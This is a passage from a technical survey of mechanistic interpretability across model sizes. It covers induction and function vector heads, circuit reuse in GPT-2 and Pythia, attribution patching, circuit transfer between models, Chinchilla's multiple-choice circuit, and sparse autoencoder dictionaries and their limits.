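Induction heads do appear in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt found broadly similar induction scores at every model size they tested, and Tom Lieberum reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 XL and the 2.7B GPT-Neo in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but most are in the first half of the layers in the 24- and 40-layer models.

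*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three more models: a baseline, one whose depth grew and one that loops. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. With larger shares of heads removed, however, removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the baseline. How much a model relies on induction heads can therefore depend on its design as well as its size.

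### Few-shot evidence for induction heads

The choice of measure can't explain every disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and concluded that induction heads are fundamental to few-shot performance. They mean-ablated the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest induction-style attention, and compared this with removing random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they didn't. In another, the labels depended on the kinds of words in a pair, such as a fruit and an animal. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50.

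| Model and task | Intact | 1% of heads removed, induction | 1% removed, random | Induction pattern blocked in the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 88.2 |

Removing 3 percent of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, all induction heads, lowered its accuracy on word pairs to 69.4 percent, compared with 98.3 percent when random heads were removed. The effect also appeared on ordinary text. When the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing about ten induction heads, or 1 percent of the total, took away 63.8 percent of the benefit of examples in the prompt, while removing random heads took away 11.8 percent.

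Crosbie and Shutova did not control for function vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt attribute the result to that omission. The last column of the table is harder to explain this way. There, the researchers kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind, such as the labels after each colon. This hurt performance about as much as removing the heads. But function vector heads may need that attention pattern too, since they also have to read the examples. In Wang's study, the heads that supported the right answer put 34 to 52 percent of their attention on the examples' labels.

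The tasks also differ. When the labels are "Foo" and "Bar", the right answer nearly always appears earlier in the prompt, so the model can copy it. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming a country's capital, require a word that isn't in the prompt. Within the same model, induction heads could matter a lot for the first kind of task and little for the second.

### Training a model without the reward for copying

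If induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads, a model that can't form induction heads should have trouble forming function vector heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by training two models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, using Pythia's settings. For one of them, they left out the loss on any token that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. An induction head could predict these tokens, which made up 31.7 percent of the total.

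The altered model was much worse at copying. At step 5,000, it continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model. A third model, with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5 percent, so the choice of tokens made the difference. At some point during training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached an induction score above 80 percent, but only one of the altered model's did.

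The altered model did nearly as well as the ordinary one at few-shot learning, averaging 19.5 percent against 20.6 percent on 34 tasks that required new answers. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary one 15.1 percent. Function vector heads still formed in the altered model, and its few-shot learning still depended on them.

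This counts against the idea that models need the sudden formation of induction heads before they can learn from examples. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, because the altered model kept some induction-like attention, which developed gradually. Accuracy was low in both models, and the main comparison used only one training run of each. Two more pairs of runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

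The experiment also explains why the token-loss difference is such a poor measure of few-shot learning. In the ordinary model it jumped early in training, as it had in 2022, while in the altered model it got worse. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the jump in the ordinary model disappeared. Copying helps with nearly a third of the training text, so a measure averaged over all of it mostly reflects copying.

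### Copying words and functions

The looser induction heads that Olsson and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 have found some support. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words. The two kinds work in parallel. Models rely on the token-level heads to copy nonsense and on the concept-level heads to translate words. Without the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Feucht and colleagues argue that the concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general. If so, a score based on random tokens, like the one in most of these ablations, could miss many of the heads that best fit the 2022 hypothesis.

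*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that seem to fall between induction heads and function vector heads. The model sees sums whose answers are all one too high, such as "3 + 4 = 8", and has to continue the pattern. With 16 examples, it did so 86 percent of the time. Path patching identified a group of heads arranged much like an induction circuit, except that they pass on the operation "add one". Each head contributes a different part of that operation, and together they raise the logit of the correct sum plus one. The researchers repeated the path patching in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, and describe the results as promising evidence that the same mechanism forms in different models.

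## Task circuits compared across model sizes

Many circuits share induction heads. Some researchers have instead looked for the whole circuit for a single task in models of several sizes. Most started from the John-and-Mary circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 384 attention heads. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on all 1,000 of their prompts. Working back from the logits, they found the same kinds of heads as in GPT-2 small. Induction and duplicate token heads detect the repeated name, three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 pass this information on, and mover heads in layers 14 to 19 copy the name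 that is not repeated.

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to the right name and lower its logit, which hurts the model on this task. Their counterpart in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead. It contributed more to the logit difference than any other head. The earlier heads that control where it attends are mostly separate from those that control the name movers, and Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have enough capacity to control the two kinds of mover independently.

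### Reusing the circuit for a second task

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" used the larger GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did badly on its second task, Colored Objects. After a worked example, the prompt lists three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among them.

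Path patching showed a circuit much like the one for names. Induction and duplicate token heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and mover heads copy a colour. Between these two stages, the circuit has three content gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. Researchers had earlier described this type of head in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Content gatherer heads carry information about the object in question to the last position, which steers the mover heads toward the right tokens, whereas inhibition heads steer them away from wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent. Blocking the same attention in random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent.

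To measure the overlap, they kept the 2 percent of heads with the largest effects at each stage of path patching. The two circuits had 25 heads in common. Four heads appeared only in the name circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three only in the colour circuit (the content gatherers), so the overlap is

25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 78 percent

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads out of 384 would share about two heads, a similarity of about 4 percent.

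Merullo and colleagues also compared the name circuit with a year-comparison circuit in GPT-2 medium and reported a 17 percent overlap (3 out of 18), dividing by the size of the year circuit alone. The Jaccard similarity would be 7 percent (3 out of 44), so the contrast with the colour task is larger than it appears from their figures. They note that researchers have no agreed way to measure overlap, partly because they choose the threshold that decides which heads belong to a circuit.

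The inhibition heads and head 19.1 were active on the colour task but did nothing useful. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced all four heads to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the model still got right every example it had got right before.

Part of this gain would occur even if the rest of the circuit didn't exist. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours helps on its own, and that change alone raised accuracy to 78.1 percent. The result for the three inhibition heads is better evidence of the circuit. Changing only those heads raised accuracy to 81.5 percent. With all four heads changed, the movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the logits on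 average, as expected from the name circuit. The experiment tests how the heads are connected, but it isn't a practical way to fix the model's errors, because the researcher has to know which colours are wrong.

The overlap between the two tasks shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits for each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several heads on XL's list for the name task still acted as movers on the colour task, though they weren't in its top ten. Ten heads are also a smaller share of a larger model, 1.4 percent of the heads in GPT-2 large and 0.8 percent in GPT-2 XL, so the lists can miss shared heads that rank lower.

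### Scoring every connection at once

Path patching takes too many runs to repeat on hundreds of models. Edge attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate based on gradients. For the connection from one component to another, the score is

score = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*L*/∂*b*

where *a* is the sender's output on the clean prompt, *a*′ its output on the corrupted prompt, *b* the receiver's input, and *L* the measure of performance. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*b* gives how fast *L* changes as *b* changes, so the product estimates how much *L* would move if the receiver got the corrupted output. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get gradients, supply the numbers for every connection in the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a version for whole components and notes that it takes one line of code.

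Attribution patching can give poor estimates of the real effects of patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced the method for edges, reports that its scores explained only 27 percent of the variation in the real effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. The method still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand, because recovering them requires only a roughly correct ranking of the edges.

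Attribution patching misses a component's effect when the gradient is zero. Suppose the logit difference rises one for one with a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. A head supplies a signal of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the head lowers the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero too. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) fixes this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two inputs. Here the gradient is 0 for two thirds of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average is one third. Multiplying by (0 − 3) gives the correct effect, −1. With *m* points, the method needs about *m* times as much computation.

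### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used this second method to find circuits at all 154 checkpoints of the Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. They studied four tasks:

- John and Mary, with 70 prompts, where the corrupted prompt swaps the giver and so reverses the answer.
- Pronouns, also with 70 prompts, such as choosing "he" over "she" to continue a sentence about Paul.
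- Comparing years, with 200 prompts.
- Subject-verb agreement, with 200 prompts, such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

For each task and checkpoint, the researchers ranked the connections by score and searched for the smallest set, up to 5 percent of all connections, that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They measured performance in the 6.9B and 12B models but did not look for circuits in them.

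On each task, every model except the 70M one finished training with about the same score. Adding parameters beyond a certain size didn't speed up learning on any task. The models from 410M to 2.8B learned the John-and-Mary task soonest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like the 160M model's. This surprised Tigges and colleagues, because earlier research had found that larger models learn some tasks sooner. They saw the same limit on four standard benchmarks of science and common-sense questions.

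To find out what sets this pace, they scored each head in each circuit on tests for known head types. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, and the ability to compare years followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as performance on the John-and-Mary task rose or just before.

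That last range contains only three of Pythia's checkpoints, and one model could take up to four times as long as another to form name movers and still fall within it. The model sizes therefore agree, but only roughly. Their agreement may also be partly due to the training text, which all Pythia sizes read in the same order. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often those skills help predict the text, so every model trained on the same text would learn each skill at a similar point. Comparing models trained on different text could test this.

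### New heads in the same roles

In the 160M model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost that function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it. Performance hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, the compensation that researchers had seen in GPT-2 small after removing heads, may play a part, but they didn't test this.

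Heads could trade places while the method stayed the same, or the method could change too. To tell which, they worked out the John-and-Mary circuit of the 160M model at the end of training and divided it into three steps. They then computed the following ratio for each step at each checkpoint:

effect of ablating the identified heads / effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step

The ratio stayed above 70 percent for name movers and copy suppression heads acting on the logits. It was generally above 50 percent for S-inhibition heads acting on the name movers, and for induction and duplicate token heads acting on the S-inhibition heads. None of the ratios changed sharply when individual heads changed. They also remained high in the larger models up to 2.8B parameters, where Tigges and colleagues tested about a third of the checkpoints.

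The ratios show that the same roles account for most of the effect throughout. Heads that fit no known type produce up to 30 percent of the effect on the logits and up to about half of the effect at the earlier steps. These heads could implement a second mechanism. The researchers set the cut-offs that decide whether a head counts as a name mover. They acknowledge that the cut-offs can be arbitrary, but they applied the same ones everywhere.

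The algorithm also varied in its details. The 160M model's circuit has no duplicate token heads, while the larger models' circuits do. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat, help in Pythia. When these heads act, the model already strongly predicts both names, and the heads lower the score of the name that has appeared more often, which is the wrong answer.

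Tigges and colleagues contrast this with the harmful negative heads of the original GPT-2 circuit. But head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also suppresses the repeated name, so the difference doesn't separate GPT-2 models from Pythia models. Size doesn't explain it either, since Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small.

| Role in the John-and-Mary circuit | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M | Larger Pythia models, to 2.8B |
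|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the repeated name | induction and duplicate token heads | induction and duplicate token heads | induction heads only | induction and duplicate token heads |
| Steer the movers away from it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy the other name | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lower a name's logit | mostly the right name | the repeated name | the repeated name | the repeated name |

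GPT-2 small is the exception in the last row. Researchers could test whether its behaviour comes from the design or from the one seed that OpenAI released by looking for it in Stanford's retrained copies.

### Circuit size and overlap

Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of components in each model's circuits over training and compared the averages with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for both the John-and-Mary task and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for comparing years and 0.6 for pronouns. In larger models, more heads take on the same role, so individual heads aren't more specialised.

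The trend is plausible but rests on few data points. Pythia has six sizes between 70M and 2.8B parameters. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only the correlation for the year-comparison task does. Circuit sizes also fluctuated during training without a clear pattern.

Random differences between training runs can also change the number of heads in a circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) defines the circuit for the John-and-Mary task as the smallest set of heads whose score reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the circuits had two or three heads in models with the same 144 heads as GPT-2 small but different seeds, and four in GPT-2 small, at least among its 14 most influential heads. Wang and colleagues had listed 26 heads for GPT-2 small, so the definition of a circuit affects the count more than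 the seed does.

Head counts can be compared between models, but Jaccard similarity works only within one model, for two tasks or two points in training, because head numbers don't correspond between models. Tigges and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare each checkpoint's circuit with those before it, and found that larger models' circuits changed less and had fewer sudden shifts. Circuit size may explain part of this difference. If one head replaces another in a circuit of 10, the similarity to the old circuit is 9/11, or 0.82, while in a circuit of 50 it is 49/51, or 0.96.

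Overlap is also a weak guide to whether a circuit works on another version of a task. Rai and colleagues found circuits separately for several versions of the same task and tested 136 pairs of versions in three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. The median overlap of the two circuits' connections was nearly the same when both transferred (0.54) as when only one did (0.55), and was lower when neither did (0.45).

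### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If small and large models solve a task in similar ways, a circuit found in the small one should help to locate the circuit in the large one. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* tests this directly. Its method starts with an importance score for each head and MLP layer of the small model, which come from a gradient method like the ones above. A matrix *W* turns them into scores for the large model:

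large-model scores = small-model scores × *W*

For Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, *W* has 528 rows and 700 columns, one for each head and MLP layer. The training procedure adjusts *W* as follows:

1. Convert each predicted score into a number *g* between 0 and 1.
2. Run the large model on a corrupted prompt, replacing each component's activation with *g* × clean + (1 − *g*) × corrupted.
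3. Change *W* so that the output comes closer to the clean output, with a penalty on the average *g* so that the answer can't be to restore everything.

The training never uses a known circuit for the large model. In the hardest test, *W* predicts the circuit for a task that was also left out of training.

To score a prediction, the researchers keep a growing share of the top-ranked components, measure how much of the model's performance returns at each step, and take the area under the resulting curve. An untrained *W* scores 0.25. The reference score comes from a direct search, which applies the gradient method to the large model itself. The table gives the average over up to six tasks, including arithmetic and science questions, and the score for the John-and-Mary task alone. All the predictions are for tasks left out of training.

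| Small model → large model | Average, direct search | Average, predicted | John and Mary, direct search | John and Mary, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
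| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.45 | 0.21 | 1.42 | 0.25 |

The predicted circuits do best for Llama-3 1B → 3B, where they beat the direct search on average. In control experiments, shuffling the small model's scores, shuffling the columns of *W*, or matching components by relative depth brought most results back to near 0.25, which suggests that *W* has learned something specific.

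However, the direct search is a weak reference in the 3B model, where it scored between 0.25 and 0.28 on the John-and-Mary task and both arithmetic tasks, hardly better than an untrained *W*. The paper explains this by saying that gradient methods become less reliable as models grow, so a small model can give a cleaner signal. Its own Llama-3 results don't fit this explanation, because the direct search scored far higher in the 8B model than in the 3B one.

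Predictions from the 1B model scored about the same on average in the 3B model (0.44) and the 8B model (0.46), so transfer did not weaken between those sizes. The gap to the direct search opened because the direct search improved. Predicting from a model closer in size doesn't always help. Starting from the 3B instead of the 1B model improved the prediction for the 8B model on the John-and-Mary task but made the average worse. For Qwen-2.5, predictions scored barely above 0.25 even between neighbouring sizes.

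The GPT-2 result is the hardest to reconcile with the earlier work. Merullo and colleagues found the same roles in GPT-2 small and medium by hand, yet on the same task and models, the trained *W* predicts no better than an untrained one. The direct search scores 1.42, which is possible because a circuit without the heads that work against the answer can do better than the full model. Training on the wrong tasks can't fully explain the poor prediction, since a *W* trained on the John-and-Mary task itself scored 0.22. A person can recognise a mover head in the larger model by what it attends to and copies, but *W* uses only the importance of each component.

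Even where the method works, it saves computation only after several tasks, because training *W* requires many runs of the large model. For the John-and-Mary prediction, the training set contained 55,280 prompts from the other tasks.

### How far the agreement goes

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for their smaller models. They expect that harder tasks, which small models can't do and which can be solved in more ways, may show different trends. They checked the algorithm through training only for the John-and-Mary task, using 70 prompts. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one version of this task often fails on another, so two models that match on one set of prompts may not match on the task as a whole.

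Merullo and colleagues also chose their second task partly because its solution looked similar to the first task's. In preliminary tests, they found almost no overlap between the name circuit and the circuits for other tasks, such as comparing numbers. The 78 percent overlap is therefore an example of how much two tasks can share, not an estimate of the typical amount.

All the circuits in Tigges and colleagues' study come from Pythia, whose sizes share a design and training text. Merullo and colleagues' work adds a second family, but there too a single laboratory built every size to the same plan. *Architecture, Not Scale* tested the John-and-Mary task with 500 sentences per model in Pythia up to 6.9B and in Qwen-2.5 up to 7B. The two families differ in design, since Qwen-2.5 uses grouped-query attention and Pythia doesn't. But they also differ in training text, so a difference between their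 results can't be attributed to design alone.

The evidence for shared roles is strongest for the John-and-Mary task, where two groups working on different model families found nearly the same sequence of steps. Someone who wants to edit or switch off a mechanism in a large model can use these findings as a list of head types to look for, but still has to find out which heads they are and how many there are. In Pythia-160M, this changed during training.

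## Methods developed on small models and then run on large ones

Researchers can look for a known type of head in a large model only if patching and their other methods work at that size. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested the methods on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They could read and change the model's activations because they worked at Google DeepMind, which built Chinchilla and kept its weights private.

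### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

The researchers chose a skill that the smaller Chinchilla models lack. The MMLU benchmark consists of exam questions on subjects from biology to accounting, each with four answers labelled A to D. The table shows percent accuracy when the model has to choose the right letter and when it has to choose the right answer text.

| Model | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
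| Chinchilla 1B | 25 | 27 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26 | 32 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68 | 65 |

The 7B model has learned some of the answers but can't match them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with made-up questions that required no facts, on which only the 70B model did better than chance. They then studied how the 70B model gets from the right answer to its letter, but not how it finds the answer.

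Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Patching each of them on 128 prompts would take 665,600 runs. Lieberum and colleagues avoided most of these runs because each component adds its output to the residual stream, as in GPT-2. With the scale factor of the last normalisation held fixed, a single run per prompt gives every component's direct contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D. They subtracted the average over the four letters, so a component that raises all four equally scored zero.

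Lieberum and colleagues patched only the 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) that accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. When they copied in these components' outputs from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly gave that prompt's answer instead.

The most informative group, called correct letter heads, attends from the last position to the label of the right answer and copies it. Content gatherer heads, the type that Merullo and colleagues later found in GPT-2 medium, supply the correct letter heads with information from the text of the right answer. Other heads attend to all four letters about equally or mostly to one fixed letter. Most of the 13 MLP layers raise the scores of only one or two particular letters.

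Lieberum and colleagues then studied what information the correct letter heads use in their queries and keys. After subtracting the average query and key, they found that three directions were enough to describe what remained. Replacing the full queries and keys with three-dimensional versions did not hurt the heads' performance. This is not very surprising, because any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The keys for A, B, C and D formed a tetrahedron, as expected for four equally distinct labels.

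One guess was that the three numbers encode "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. To test this, the researchers changed the prompts. Changing the separators between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did the task badly. The heads therefore seem to use both an answer's place in the list and the identity of its label.

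The researchers also couldn't explain why the two components with the largest direct effect on the logits had a much smaller effect when patched. Later layers may have weakened logits that were too strong, or backup heads may have compensated for the patched components, as they do in GPT-2 small.

Nanda, a co-author but not a main contributor, wrote in a post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that the standard techniques "basically continued to work", though the infrastructure was painful and the manual analysis took many months. He guessed that such circuits are messy at every model size, and became mildly more optimistic about working on small models, where results come sooner. The study supports his claim that the techniques continued to work for patching and attention patterns, but it covers one algorithmic task on six subjects that Chinchilla handles well.

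### Superposition

Treating an MLP layer as a single component, as the Chinchilla study did, leaves out most of what happens inside it. Examining neurons one by one often doesn't help, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. In one small model, a neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

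A layer with two neurons can represent three features by giving each one a direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. When only one feature is active, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along each of the others gives −½, the cosine of 120 degrees. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If two features are active at once, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each active feature looks half as strong as it is. The arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time.

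A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by learning a dictionary of feature directions and rewriting each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. For an activation vector *x*, the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used computes

*f* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = Σ *fᵢ dᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, *dᵢ* is its direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrix *M*, whose rows are the directions, and the vector *b*, to minimise

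loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and α sets its size. Each direction is fixed at length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a single feature of true strength *c* is active and the autoencoder gives it strength *f*, the loss is (*c* − *f*)² + α*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *c* − α/2. With α = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a value of 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 gets a value of 0.

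The autoencoder is trained without labels for its features, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards. They usually do this by reading the text on which each feature is active, or by having a language model write a description and use it to predict the feature's activity on new text.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic started with a transformer that has one layer and 512 MLP neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", because reading tables of words from the weights fails at its MLP layer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

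In a small test, a member of Bricken and colleagues' team scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. He could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron, while the median sample of a feature's activity fitted a confident and specific explanation. The team also trained a second transformer from a different seed. Features in the first had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest match in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

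To find how much of the layer the dictionary captured, they ran the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and computed

share recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with layer zeroed − normal loss)

The dictionary with 4,096 features recovered 79 percent. One with 131,072 features and a lower penalty on feature activity recovered 94.5 percent. The researchers warned that the remaining loss may come from a long tail of rare features that each explain very little.

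*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Training one dictionary took less than an hour on one GPU. Some features had a clear role. For example, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly lowered the logit of a following "s". On the John-and-Mary task, patching a few features in Pythia-410M changed the model's answer as much as patching a larger number of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

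The advantage over other methods shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The reconstructions also lost information. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40, an increase of 0.47 in the loss.

Researchers could vary one thing at a time on GPT-2 small with little compute. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes eight sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at layer 8, each on 300 million tokens. Their sizes double from 768 to 98,304 features. Each doubling increased the share of loss recovered by a smaller amount, and the last added at most 0.3 percentage points.

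OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes dictionaries for GPT-2 small and for a series of models that share GPT-4's design, including GPT-4 itself. These autoencoders avoid the weakening described above by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token instead of penalizing activity.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and monuments. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text.

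| Model | Activations | Features | How much the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | MLP layer | 4,096 | 79% of the layer's effect on the loss |
| One-layer transformer | MLP layer | 131,072 | 94.5% of the layer's effect on the loss |
| GPT-2 small | stream, layer 8 | 768 | 88 or 92% of the loss |
| GPT-2 small | stream, layer 8 | 98,304 | 97 or 98% of the loss |
| GPT-4 | stream, five sixths of the way through | 16 million | predictions like those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute |
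| Claude 3 Sonnet | stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | at least 65% of the variance in the activations |

The last column doesn't show whether the method became better or worse with size, because the measures differ. GPT-2 small has two figures because one compares with zeroing the stream and the other with replacing it by its average. Zeroing the whole stream is far more destructive than zeroing one MLP layer, so the same percentage is easier to reach. If GPT-2 small's normal loss were 3.5 and zeroing the stream raised it to about 10.8, the loss from guessing at random among its 50,257 tokens, recovering 98 percent of the increase would still leave the loss 0.15 too high. The right token would then get about 14 percent less probability on average.

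OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 shows that the parts the dictionary missed matter, because a model that performs as if it had been trained with a tenth of the compute is considerably worse than GPT-4.

Another problem in the Claude results is that larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features, which Templeton and colleagues defined as features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, leaving roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features.

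### Warnings that cost little to produce

An interpretable dictionary doesn't prove that a model uses the features in it. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the same set of values. The dictionary for the shuffled model contained many features that responded to a single token, and others that they couldn't sensibly describe. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone would.

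In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights and scored the features automatically. The scores were similar to those for trained models across several model sizes. The most likely reason is that text itself is sparse. A random network still gives each token its own embedding, so an autoencoder can find features for particular tokens, which are easy to describe and predict.

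The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a person reading features from the shuffled model could tell that something was missing, while the automatic score did not reflect this. A high automatic score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found something a model learned, unless the researcher compares it with the score for a random model. This matters most for large models, since nobody can read millions of features by hand. Measuring the features' effects on the model's output is a stronger check, because the autoencoder is not trained on those effects.

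Small models also showed that the dictionary's size affects which features appear. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 features had three base64 features, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues took this splitting as a sign of an underlying set of true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* disputes that dictionaries reveal such basic units. Cunningham and colleagues had seen a hint of the same problem in Pythia. When they varied the penalty on feature activity, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out as the right one.

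### Do methods rank alike on GPT-2 and on larger models?

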